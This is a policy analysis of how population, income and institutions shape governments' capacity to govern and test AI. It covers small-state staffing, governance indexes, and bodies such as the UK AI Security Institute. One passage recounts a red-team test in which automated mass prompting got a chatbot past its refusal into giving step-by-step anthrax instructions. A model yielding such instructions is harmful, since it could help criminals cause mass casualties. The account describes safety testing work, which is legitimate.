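Population and governance capacity also have different effects in the model, because the time needed to replace a specialist depends largely on how many suitable people live in the country, while the length of stay depends more on pay and career prospects. If a populous country with a weak administration keeps a specialist for two years and finds another in three months, its single post is empty for an average of 41 days a year. In a small country that also keeps people for two years but needs a year to replace them, the post is empty for 122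 days a year. A rich small state can do little to enlarge its pool of candidates, but it can pay people to stay longer. If replacement takes a year, doubling the average stay from five years to ten cuts the time the post is empty from 61 days a year to 33, the same reduction as halving the replacement time.

These inputs are all assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, and a populous country with a hiring freeze may take far longer than three months. But the general pattern has support. Randma-Liiv writes that whole units in small administrations can flourish or die when one person moves. Baldacchino's *Hitting the Limelight in Lilliput* (1994) cites several studies in which a single illness, training course or emigration disrupted a thinly staffed office.

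### Nobody to check the expert

A mistaken expert can do damage for years if nobody else in the country knows the subject, because the mistakes are harder to notice than an empty post.

Randma-Liiv explains that where a field has only one or two specialists, nobody local can judge how good they are, and in some cases individuals or whole units have got away with poor work. A manager who suspects a problem may still write a kind appraisal, because manager and specialist will keep meeting outside work, at church or family events.

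Baldacchino, a Maltese social scientist, describes becoming a national authority on worker cooperatives, adult education, survey design and shooting stars, as well as Malta's specialist on labour and development. The local press praised a handbook on meteors that Baldacchino wrote with no formal scientific training past the age of 17, but foreign reviewers did not like it. Academics at the University of the West Indies in Barbados, whom Baldacchino interviewed in 1992, described the same thing in their own fields. In a small country, people become experts almost by default, because there is "no one around to challenge one's bluff". Some of these experts would stand out anywhere, but a minister has no easy way of telling which ones.

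One autobiographical account and some interviews on a single campus are limited evidence, and they predate the web. A minister today can check an adviser's claims about a well-known AI model against tests published abroad. Those tests don't help in judging, for example, whether the country's own benefits data are good enough to train a fraud model. Baldacchino also describes the usual remedy, which is to bring in a foreign expert. When a school in Barbados had an asbestos problem, the government brought in experts from Atlanta, although one interviewee said the island had the expertise. A foreign reviewer has the advantage of having no relatives in the ministry, but leaves when the contract ends.

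Outside auditors, charities and a journalist questioned Britain's fraud model for benefit advances. Small states tend to have fewer such critics, and those they have are more vulnerable to pressure. A journalist in St Kitts and Nevis told Corbett and colleagues that local media hesitate to criticise the finances of large companies for fear of losing their sponsorship.

Conflicts of interest make the problem worse. A Surinamese politician described members of parliament who also work as policy advisers in ministries or run public institutions, and who vote on their employers' budgets. Randma-Liiv quotes an earlier study by David Murray in which a ministry's secretary also sits on the board of a utility. In AI policy, the conflict would likely involve a university lecturer who advises the ministry on the law, helps the regulator examine a bank's credit-scoring system and consults for the bank.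 Each role is reasonable on its own, and the country may have nobody else to ask.

The usual safeguard against conflicts of interest is to exclude anyone with a tie to the company concerned. Suppose each specialist has a one in three chance of having worked for a given supplier. A government with one specialist then has no eligible adviser in a third of cases. With two specialists this falls to one case in nine, and with four to about one in 80, if the ties are independent. Ties are seldom independent in a small economy, where one telecoms company or bank may have employed nearly everybody with the right skills. A strict rule would then leave the regulator without advice, so a government may do better to publish its advisers' interests and get a second opinion from abroad on important cases.

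### Malta, Samoa and Suriname

Much of the literature on local government assumes that small units work better because officials are closer to the people. In *How does population size influence administrative performance?* (2024), Jugl, Veenendaal and colleagues test this in three small countries that differ in nearly everything except size. They reason that anything the three have in common is probably due to their small populations.

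| | Malta | Samoa | Suriname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 460,000 | 205,000 | 615,000 |
| Income per person, adjusted for prices | $44,000 | $6,500 | $16,500 |
| Party system | Two parties | One dominant party until 2021 | Many parties, largely ethnic |
| Interviews | 23 | 27 | 21 |

The interviews with officials, politicians, journalists and others took place between 2011 and 2018, and most lasted between 20 and 60 minutes. They covered three aspects of performance.

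Representativeness, meaning how far civil servants resemble the population they serve, should be easy to achieve in a small country whose people are much alike. Suriname's population is more varied, and its parties divide the ministries among themselves, so one ministry may employ mostly people of Indian descent and another mostly people of Indonesian descent. In Malta the governing party appoints its supporters to public positions. Samoa did better on gender, since the shortage of qualified people helped women into senior posts, and eight of its 17 heads of department were women. But children of wealthy families have an advantage when they apply for those posts because they can study abroad more easily. Students on government scholarships have to come back and work for a set period, and some are reluctant to stay longer under less educated managers.

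The interviews gave mixed evidence on transparency. A Samoan minister said that nobody can hide corruption in a country where everyone knows everyone. But the same closeness lets citizens bypass the official procedure and ask a minister directly for a favour. A Maltese minister described a call from a colleague about an agency's plan to remove two parking spaces from a street where eight families voted for that colleague. A Surinamese minister had dealt with two such requests that day before reaching the office.

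Service delivery suffered in all three countries, according to Jugl and colleagues. A senior Maltese official said that the administration spends its time on individual complaints and makes little long-term policy. Suriname has "ghost officers", who owe their jobs to a political party, draw a salary and stay at home. Patronage may therefore explain part of the large payrolls in very small countries, which Carroll and colleagues took as a sign that every state needs a minimum staff.

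The design compares only small states, so it cannot isolate the effect of size, a weakness Jugl had pointed out in other people's research two years earlier. The three countries also share features other than size, since all are democracies and former colonies. The study by Corbett and colleagues answers part of this objection, because it also found entrenched patronage in Liechtenstein, which was not colonised in modern times. But its confirmation is only partly independent, because two researchers worked on both studies, both list 27 interviews in Samoa and 21 in Suriname, and both include what seems to be the same politician's complaint about double salaries.

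Patronage exists in large countries too, and Jugl and colleagues claim only that smallness makes it more likely. In a country split evenly between two parties, a government that trusts only its own supporters can use about half of a pool of AI policy experts that was already too small. After an election, a new government of this kind would also replace the advisers, which is one of the events that empty both posts at once.

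### Short lines of communication

Small administrations have advantages. *Small states and a more nuanced understanding of central government coordination* reviews studies of several countries and concludes that small states often need less coordination and that close personal relations make it easier. Officials in Luxembourg told Jugl that short, direct contacts help them react faster. According to the forum.lu article, heads of department there also have a better overview than their counterparts in large countries, which helps keep offices from working in isolation. Luxembourg's 2014 digital strategy relied on informal cooperation among three ministries, with few new formal structures.

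A decision such as whether to keep a fraud model draws on statistics, law, casework and cost. In a large department, different people know these things, and they may never meet. A single official in a small ministry might know all four and could tell the minister within a day that the model costs more than it saves. But that official would have less time than a specialist to notice that the error rates were calculated using a doubtful method.

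The speed of decisions also depends on who makes them. Corbett and colleagues argue that concentrated power is a greater problem for small states than coordination, which they accept is easy. Jugl and colleagues add that concentrated power can slow an administration because everything waits for a few senior people. Small islands have accordingly had mixed results in crises. Boswell and colleagues compare COVID-19 vaccination campaigns in Samoa and Saint Lucia, which each have roughly 200,000 inhabitants. Samoa reached one of the highest vaccination rates in the world and Saint Lucia one of the lowest.

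The Cayman Islands, a rich British territory of 89,000 people, offer an example from AI policy. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the islands' digital strategy taskforce, describes the work in *When the framework doesn't fit*. The territory has a small civil service and no AI regulator, and Deasey-Weinstein thinks creating one would make no sense at that scale. The plan is to equip existing bodies to handle AI, including the financial regulator, which already works with risk-based rules, and the Ombudsman, which already deals with cross-border compliance. Deasey-Weinstein writes that all the relevant decision-makers fit into one room and that the government can try out an approach and revise it within months. This is an opinion article by someone leading the work, and it gives no results from such a trial, so the claim about speed is plausible but has little evidence behind it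 yet.

Deasey-Weinstein is building a network of advisers abroad to provide expertise that the Cayman Islands lack. It includes the British government's former chief technology officer, the leadership of AI Singapore, Malta's national AI coordinator and the team at the Digital Isle of Man. A successor would find the regulators and their legal powers in place, but the contacts might be harder to inherit unless the advisers come to see themselves as advising the islands' government and not just a colleague they know.

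## Why do some small countries govern AI well and some large ones poorly?

Jugl, a public administration scholar at Bocconi University in Milan, studied countries from Seychelles to China and found that administrative performance rises with population up to a point and then falls, so midsize countries do best if other things are equal. This suggests that depending on a few experts is not the main thing holding governments back, because if it were, administration would improve steadily as countries got bigger.

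### Why midsize countries might do best

Jugl's theory weighs the benefits of specialisation against the difficulties of managing a large organisation. A large administration can give each task to someone who does little else, but it needs more managers and formal procedures, and its departments know less about each other's work. A small one coordinates easily but has few specialists and struggles to stay impartial. A midsize country might have enough specialists and still coordinate them without much formality. Its AI regulator could employ both lawyers and engineers, who would still know the people buying software for the health ministry.

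Let s be the logarithm of a country's population and y its performance. The simplest curve of this kind is y = a + bs + cs². If c is negative, the curve is an inverted U that peaks at s = –b/2c. Researchers who fit a straight line to the same countries may find no effect of size, because the low scores at both ends cancel out. This could be one reason why the results disagree. Jugl and colleagues cite a 2006 study by the economist Andrew Rose that found no effect of size on many public service outcomes. Jugl (2021), reviewing a book by the political scientists John Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal, notes that they also found no clear effect on the quality of public services.

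One of Jugl's measures of performance is Government Effectiveness, a World Bank score that combines surveys and expert opinion on a country's public services and officials. The data cover several years, but population changes too slowly for one country's record to show much about the effect of size. Jugl therefore used a model that separates each country's average population from its yearly deviations from that average. The estimated effect of size comes from comparing the averages, which vary widely between countries. Control variables hold other differences between countries constant, but only those that have been measured.

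A country may also grow because it is well run, for example if good services attract migrants. To account for this, Jugl used an instrumental variable, a third factor that affects population but has no other connection to performance. The analyst predicts each country's population from this factor alone and checks whether the prediction is still related to performance. The method's weakness is that nobody can prove the factor has no other connection to performance.

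The inverted U survived these checks and was most pronounced among democracies. *Finding the Golden Mean* (Jugl, 2019) had already found the same shape worldwide and among democracies. Research on single organisations gives the theory less support. *Organizational Size and Public Service Performance*, by Walker, Andrews and colleagues, pooled 122 results from 45 articles and mostly found no relationship between organisational size and performance. But a small agency in a large country can recruit from a larger population than an agency in a small state can.

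Jugl's curve describes a tendency among countries that are otherwise alike. Jugl writes that income explains a great deal of the worldwide variation in performance, and does not claim that size is the main cause of good administration.

Jugl used government documents, earlier research and interviews to trace how size affects administration in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany. All three are rich democracies and founding members of the EU, so they have similar incomes and political systems, but their populations are about 0.6, 18 and 83 million respectively. Luxembourg has the quick personal contacts and the shortage of officials that the theory predicts for a small state. The theory also predicts that Germany will have more specialists but more trouble coordinating them, and that the Netherlands will have some of the advantages of both.

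Three cases can illustrate how size works but not measure how much it matters. Luxembourg is much richer per person than the other two. Germany is a federation whose states carry out most federal laws, which may slow coordination regardless of population. Jugl writes in *Small States, Smart Solutions* that small states on average perform about as well as larger EU and OECD countries. That fits an inverted U if small and very large countries fall short by similar amounts, but it may also mean the curve is shallow among rich countries.

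### Small countries that grew

Bin Khalid and Monroe's draft paper *The Blessings of Scarcity* (2023) criticizes research on small states for leaving out countries that were small, prospered and grew. They examined 82 states that became independent between 1946 and 1975. Of these, 28 averaged fewer than 1 million inhabitants during those decades, and 16 of the 28 have since passed 1 million. Fiji and the United Arab Emirates each had about 600,000 people in 1976. Fiji still has fewer than a million, while the Emirates have more than nine million, so a sample of today's small states includes Fiji but not the Emirates.

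An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose there are ten small countries and ten midsize ones, and in each group five countries score 70 for their administration and five score 50. Both groups average 60, so size makes no difference. If three of the high-scoring small countries then grow to midsize, the small-country average falls to about 56 and the midsize average rises to about 62. A researcher comparing the groups at that point would see a midsize advantage that size did not cause.

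Bin Khalid and Monroe estimate that, after controlling for other factors, average income per person between 1976 and 2020 was about 75 percent higher in the countries that started small. The advantage looked smaller when they classified countries by their population in 2020. They attribute it to policies that small new states had little choice about. These states had to import most goods, so they opened their markets, and they needed a minimum number of officials, so they had large public sectors. Both policies lasted after the populations grew. Bin Khalid and Monroe also compare Oman with neighbouring South Yemen. Both were among the poorest countries in the world in the 1970s, but by 1990 Oman's income per person was more than ten times as high as South Yemen's. Oman also had much more oil, so the comparison is a weak test.

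If Bin Khalid and Monroe are right, some countries in the middle of Jugl's curve owe their good administration to policies from when they were small. The curve would then understate what small countries can achieve, though probably not by much. Of the 16 countries that outgrew the limit, only about four (Kuwait, Mauritania, Oman and the Emirates) clearly have more than 3 million people today, so most have not moved far along the curve. Not all of the 16 were successes, since the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Lesotho and Mauritania grew without becoming rich. Bin Khalid and Monroe also measured prosperity, rule of law and stability, not the quality of administration, and their income result loses statistical significance when they leave out states that became independent after 1970. Their criticism does not address the other end of the curve, because it gives no reason why very large countries should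 do worse.

Another kind of selection may make small countries look better than they are. *Is there a size premium for nations?* (Damijan, Damijan and Parcero, 2024) compared about 200 countries over 50 years, grouped into five size classes because some public goods, such as monitoring national airspace, need a minimum size. Small countries were richer than large ones, but they paid more per person for essential public goods and seemed to get less for their money in health and education. The paper draws on a theory that only regions able to afford these higher costs become or remain separate countries. If the theory is right, many small states are rich because poorer regions never became independent, and their wealth would be weak evidence for the benefits of being small.

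### What AI governance indexes measure

Jugl's statistics concern administration in general. One of the broader comparisons for AI is the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the index's second edition in 2026. According to the press release carried by the business news site Zawya, the think tank worked with 135 regional experts to compare 135 countries in five areas: the use of AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The evidence runs from November 2023 to September 2025, so the scores don't reflect anything governments have done since then.

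The average score is about 35 out of 100. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases where a country had an active framework, such as a law, strategy or guideline. In the Global South, loosely the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the figure was 45 percent. Non-binding texts made up 78 percent of frameworks there, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Only 18 percent of all countries require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use. In the rest, outsiders may not know which systems to ask about, and checking depends on the government's own specialists.

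AI strategies can spread much faster than specialists because a ministry can adapt another country's strategy in a few months, while training an evaluator takes years. Stanford HAI finds that national AI strategies are multiplying fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. In the Global South, the average number of topics covered by national frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions of the index.

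None of the index's five areas covers how many AI specialists a government employs. Prabhakar and colleagues state that they score what policies provide on paper and do not estimate how successfully they are enforced. They also exclude a country's economy and AI workforce from the score, so that no country gains simply from being large or rich. This is sensible for comparing policies, but it means a well-drafted plan can score well even if the posts it describes are vacant.

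Nobody seems to have published an analysis of an AI governance index by both population and income. The closest evidence is the gap in average scores between the Global North (55) and the Global South (27). The two groups differ mainly in wealth, and each contains both large and small countries, so the gap is evidence about income but not about population. Someone with the scores could fairly easily fit Jugl's curve to them, controlling for income. The only hint of a midsize advantage so far is that the Netherlands, Jugl's midsize case, came first in the index's first edition (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024). The Netherlands is also rich, so this is very weak evidence.

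### Singapore, India and Nigeria

Singapore, India and Nigeria differ in population, wealth and governance capacity. Evidence is scarcest on pay and recruitment. No published source seems to compare what the three governments pay AI specialists, so the table gives only general features of each civil service.

| | Singapore | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6 million | 1.46 billion | About 235 million |
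| Pool | 6,610 AI authors and inventors; target of 15,000 practitioners by 2028 | 50,460 AI authors and inventors | Programme to train 3 million people in technical skills |
| Pay and recruitment | Senior officials' pay tied to private-sector incomes | Most senior officials chosen as generalists by national examination | Constitution requires federal appointments to reflect the country's diversity |
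| Institutions | Mostly voluntary AI guidance | Data protection law; AI governance still taking shape | Data protection law; national AI strategy |
| Results | First in the world for institutions in 2025 (WIPO) | One AI-related law between 2016 and 2025 | 38th of 135 countries for responsible AI |

Singapore is the usual example of a small country that governs AI well. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that the national AI strategy has more than S$1 billion (about US$785 million) in public money and aims to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000. That implies a starting point of about 5,000, which is close to the 6,610 authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, so the two counts may cover similar people. The target would give Singapore 250 specialists per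 100,000 inhabitants, more than twice the density in Stanford HAI's data.

Singapore's strategy costs about US$130 per inhabitant. India could match the total for 54 cents per inhabitant, and total spending is what matters for work such as testing a general-purpose model, which costs the same in any country. Singapore can afford such a sum only because its few taxpayers are rich.

Singapore also has institutions that can spend the money well. WIPO (2025), the UN agency for intellectual property, ranked it first in the world for institutions and second for human capital and research. In January 2026, as Prabhakar and colleagues report, Singapore issued a framework for AI agents, a subject on which most governments' policies are still vague.

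Most of Singapore's AI rules are not binding. In the Global Index, countries with a high share of non-binding rules tend to score low, but a voluntary rule can work well where companies expect the government to understand what they are doing and to legislate if they ignore the rule. It is hard to say whether this works in Singapore. The RSIS commentary lists investments and initiatives, including testing tools and a guide to AI policy for other small states, but gives no evidence that they have made any AI system safer or fairer. Singapore is also a poor guide to what Malta or Samoa could do. It has about 6 million people, twice the 3 million limit some researchers use for small states, and Bin Khalid and Monroe put it among the larger new states because it had passed 1 million inhabitants in the decades after 1946.

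**India** has many technical people, but few for its population, and many of the best leave. The government has a data protection law and, in Prabhakar and colleagues' words, an "evolving AI governance structure". Its slow progress fits the falling side of Jugl's curve. Jugl quotes the political economist John Lewis, who wrote in 1991 that a government system as big as India's has an "inherent, inbuilt tendency to be cumbersome". But population cannot explain why China, with about as many people, leads the world in the Carnegie Endowment's count of elite AI researchers while India keeps few of its own. China is several times richer per person and has spent heavily on research, which probably explains much of the difference.

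How India recruits civil servants may matter as well. An examination for generalists can find very able people, but few of them will have tested a machine learning model, and the government brings in only a small number of outside specialists. India could therefore have far more engineers than Singapore and still struggle to have one advise a ministry on whether to buy an AI system.

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy announced in *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa on Latest Global AI Ranking Index* that the country rose from 80th place in the 2024 Global Index, with a score of 7.21, to 38th in 2026, with 45.93. The new score is about twice the African average of 22 and nine points below the average for the Global North. The rise mostly reflects new documents and programmes, including a national AI strategy, a data protection directive and a scheme to teach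 young people technical skills, rather than a sixfold improvement in the civil service. Changes in the scoring between editions may also have contributed.

The ministry adds that Nigeria rose from 103rd to 72nd in another ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rankings count policies, so one new strategy can raise a country's place in each.

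*Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026), by the Nigerian media freedom group Media Rights Agenda, notes that the Data Protection Act of 2023 prohibits decisions about individuals based solely on automated processing. The British benefits department built a similar safeguard into its fraud model by having an employee decide every case the model flags. To enforce the Nigerian rule, an inspector has to find out whether employees consider each case or just approve what the software recommends, which takes technical knowledge, access to the system and time. Media Rights Agenda reports that campaigners still want stronger institutions, independent oversight and more openness about the AI that public bodies use. Nigeria also collects little tax for an economy of its size, which makes it hard to pay for inspectors.

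### Population, income and institutions

Income has the clearest effect. Rich countries have far more technical specialists per inhabitant than poor ones, and they score about twice as high on the Global Index. Income also pays for the minimum team that a small country needs. But it doesn't explain everything, since Sweden has far more specialists per inhabitant than the United Arab Emirates, which is also rich.

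Population matters most in the smallest countries, which have too few people to fill specialist posts or replace those who leave. The evidence that it matters is much weaker for countries with more than a few million people. Jugl's curve is plausible, but other researchers have found that population has no clear effect on public services, and nobody has tested the curve on AI policy. Population therefore explains why Tuvalu cannot have an institute for testing AI models better than it explains why India passed one AI-related law in a decade.

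Institutions are probably the main reason India and Nigeria have so few public-sector specialists, even though both have enough people to staff any AI agency they want. This is the least certain of the three judgments because institutions are the hardest to measure. The AI indexes mostly record what a government has adopted, and expert ratings of government quality may partly reflect a country's wealth and reputation.

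The three cases cannot show how much population, income and institutions each matter. An equation that predicts performance from them has four unknowns, a weight for each cause and a constant, so infinitely many combinations of weights would fit three countries. The 135 countries in the Global Index would allow much better estimates, but rich countries tend to have strong institutions, which makes the effects of income and institutions hard to separate. If the correlation between the two were 0.9, the index would be about as informative about each as 26 countries in which they were unrelated (135 × (1 – 0.9²)). At 0.8, it would be equivalent to about 49. Population is only loosely related to either, so its effect would be easier to isolate.

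Data on more countries with unusual combinations of traits would help, especially poor countries with strong institutions and rich countries with weak ones. The data on AI specialists cover especially few small, poor countries, so it is not yet possible to tell how much a well-run government could make up for being both small and poor.

Governments can still act without knowing the exact shares. A government can do little to change its country's population, and raising national income takes decades. Within a few years, however, it can create specialist posts, change pay scales and give a regulator the right to inspect AI systems. Nigeria could sensibly start by appointing a few inspectors to enforce its existing rule on automated decisions.

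## Which governments can test the most capable AI models themselves?

Testing a frontier model requires the cooperation of the company that built it, often before the model's release, and a team that can find out what the model would help a criminal do. By contrast, an inspector enforcing Nigeria's rule on automated decisions can do most of the work inside a government office. Most of the public bodies that test frontier models are AI security institutes, called "safety institutes" in older documents. The British one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), dates from November 2023 and publishes many of its methods.

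### What a test takes

In May 2026 a reporter watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, according to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually listed materials and gave step-by-step instructions. Such a test needs an engineer to write the algorithm and a biologist to check the answer, because a chatbot can confidently give a recipe that would not work.

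Cybersecurity tests need a different kind of engineering. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem explained that the institute began by adapting public hacking puzzles, which were too simple and had no defenders watching for intruders. AISI therefore built its own simulated networks, with several operating systems, realistic connections between machines and defensive software.

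Testers also need a lot of computing power, because a test that uses too little can give a falsely reassuring result. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8 percent of the tasks in one set of cybersecurity tests were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens could break into one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

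That works out at 1.5 million tokens for each hour of expert work. A limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI used in earlier research, would therefore stop a model after the equivalent of about an hour and 40 minutes of work. AISI's measurements roughly agree. With that limit, the best models could reliably do tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could reliably do tasks that take 14 hours. A government that ran only the smaller test would underestimate the length of task the models can do by a factor of about seven. It would also underestimate how fast they are improving, because the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

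Testers also have to safely store the dangerous material their tests produce, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, and companies will want assurance that their unreleased models cannot leak. Testers therefore need secure networks and vetted staff, ideally with links to the intelligence services. AISI's interim director in May 2026 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

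A government also needs access to the models. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on companies agreeing. AISI says on its website that it has privileged access to the companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Both can be true if companies discuss their safety work but keep their training methods secret.

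### What money can buy quickly

IFP, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that a minimal US testing centre would cost $26 million a year to run, and that one able to do everything the government has asked of it would cost $84 million.

Under IFP's method, each employee costs about $350,000 a year, plus 10 percent for overheads. Contractors add 10 percent to that total and computing adds 8 percent, bringing the cost to about $454,000 per employee. The smaller budget would therefore pay for about 57 people and the larger one for about 185.

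A rich country of 550,000 people could afford the smaller centre. It would cost $47 per inhabitant, or about 0.1 percent of income in a country as rich as Malta. Finding the staff would be much harder. IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, so about 50 of the 57 would be technical. Those 50 would be 12 percent of the country's AI researchers and inventors if it had as many per person as Finland.

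Computing power is the easiest requirement to buy, because a government can rent it. It accounts for less than 7 percent of IFP's budget, about $5.7 million for the larger centre, which may be too little given AISI's results on token limits. AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, far more than its own budget.

Hiring engineers takes a government time, even when it has the money. It can raise salaries in a single budget, but it cannot match what the largest companies pay, and its hiring rules may put off people who would accept less. Biologists and security specialists with the necessary clearances are even scarcer, and secure buildings and networks take time to set up. IFP suggests that a testing centre develop its biological, chemical and nuclear tests with other departments that already have the experts. Populous countries with a nuclear or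 intelligence establishment have such departments, but most small countries do not.

Funding alone does not guarantee a government access to the most capable models. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank CFG reports that some AI companies said they worked with AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. CFG calls this anecdotal, but if it is right, a new institute has to earn access by doing good work on models that are already public.

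### The testing bodies compared

The British institute, AISI, said in a June 2026 advertisement for a new director that it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave figures of about 250 staff and 90 technical staff for August 2025. The technical team has grown while the total has apparently fallen, unless the two totals cover different groups. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 probably counts only technical staff.

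| Country or bloc | Population (millions) | Staff of the testing body | Public money | Per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | £66 million a year | $1.28 a year |
| United States | 340 | Probably fewer than 70 (July 2026) | $10 million a year | 3 cents a year |
| European Union (AI Office) | 450 | Over 140, about 40 of them on AI safety (2026) | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | 12 cents, once |
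| Singapore | 6 | – | S$50 million to set up (2022) | About $6, once |
| Canada | 41 | – | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | C$0.24 a year |
| Japan | 124 | – | Unclear in 2024 | – |
| France | 69 | – | Unclear in 2024 | – |
| South Korea | 52 | – | No details by 2024 | – |
| Australia | 28 | – | New centre opened in 2026 | – |

The funding figures for the EU, Singapore and Canada come from CFG's 2024 comparison, and a dash means that none of these sources gives a figure. Singapore's grant went to an existing research centre with a wider remit, so the figure overstates what the country set aside for testing. The AI Office is also a regulator, and most of its staff do work other than testing.

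*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at $15 million by including a government loan. The article also found that AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The staff figure in the table comes from the staff ratio.

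A country's population explains little about whether its government can test the most capable AI models. Britain has a fifth of America's population but spends about 40 times as much per person on testing. Wealth alone does not explain it either, since the United States is richer and has most of the leading developers. The difference comes mostly from political choices, which are part of governance capacity.

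The American body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, shows how those choices can weaken a good team. Transformer describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of its senior officials. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by the American centre.

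According to CFG, Singapore had tested the safeguards of a frontier model by 2024, using a research centre it already had. This is good evidence that a rich country of 6 million people can do some of this testing. No country with fewer than 3 million people has its own body in the table, although Malta, Luxembourg, Estonia and the EU's other small members share the AI Office.

### Why the AI Office struggled to hire

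The AI Office opened in 2024 with more than 100 responsibilities under the AI Act. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of Politico's reporting, says the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post in January 2026. Delescluse is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

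Transformer attributed the difficulty to several hiring rules and practices. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most people who work on frontier models in San Francisco and London. The Commission also tries to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any rule requires this and called it an implicit political wish. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Siddhi Pal of Interface said that Europe has few experts and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

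The effect of pay is less clear. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, according to Transformer. AISI pays employees below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), or about £89,000 (roughly $119,000) after income tax and national insurance. Take-home pay for the best-paid posts at the two bodies may therefore differ less than the advertised salaries do. Both offer far less than the seven-figure packages at the leading AI companies.

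Speed and nationality probably matter more. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also persuaded the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service recruitment, to relax the usual procedure. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. British law allows exceptions to open competition where the civil service needs them, and the Commission approved a class of appointments in advance, on condition that AISI held several technical and behavioural interviews and reported what it did. As AISI showed that it was meeting these conditions, the Commission let it make more appointments this way.

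These exceptions last for a fixed period, and several AISI employees described their jobs to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", so the institute must keep replacing people. Hiring without open competition also makes favouritism easier, which is why the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. The risk of favouritism would be greater in a country where everyone in the field knows each other.

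The AI Office recruited good people, including researchers from Oxford and Google, and one from AISI. At least two of its staff moved the other way in 2025. By mid-2026, it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The counts from the summer are lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations, and tportal reported 37. On 31 July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The numbers are so close that these may be the same team. If the 38 are new, the unit has roughly doubled, but it would still be well short of the 160 supervisory staff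 that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended for 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations it did not name, so that they could fix their systems first.

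AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. It published its results six days after the announcement. Mythos did much better in the tests than earlier models, although AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* recounts that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about the model. Only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with the company but would not say whether it had access. IFP notes that even in the US, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still did not have access to the model weeks later.

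The Decoder blamed the EU's exclusion on the lack of a body that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. This explanation has some merit, since AISI had tested at least 16 models by then. But the AI Office already had a safety unit with dozens of people, and two other explanations fit at least as well. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, pointed out that the Act's obligations did not bind Anthropic as long as the model was not on the EU market. AISI also cannot fine companies, whereas the AI Office is a regulator, which makes companies hesitate to open their models to it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

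Later events support the second of these. Within about two months, Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, an advisory body that does not regulate AI companies. The AI Office had hardly changed in size by then. But OpenAI agreed to give the European Commission its own cybersecurity model, so companies will sometimes deal with a regulator. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) still described most of the world as locked out in early June.

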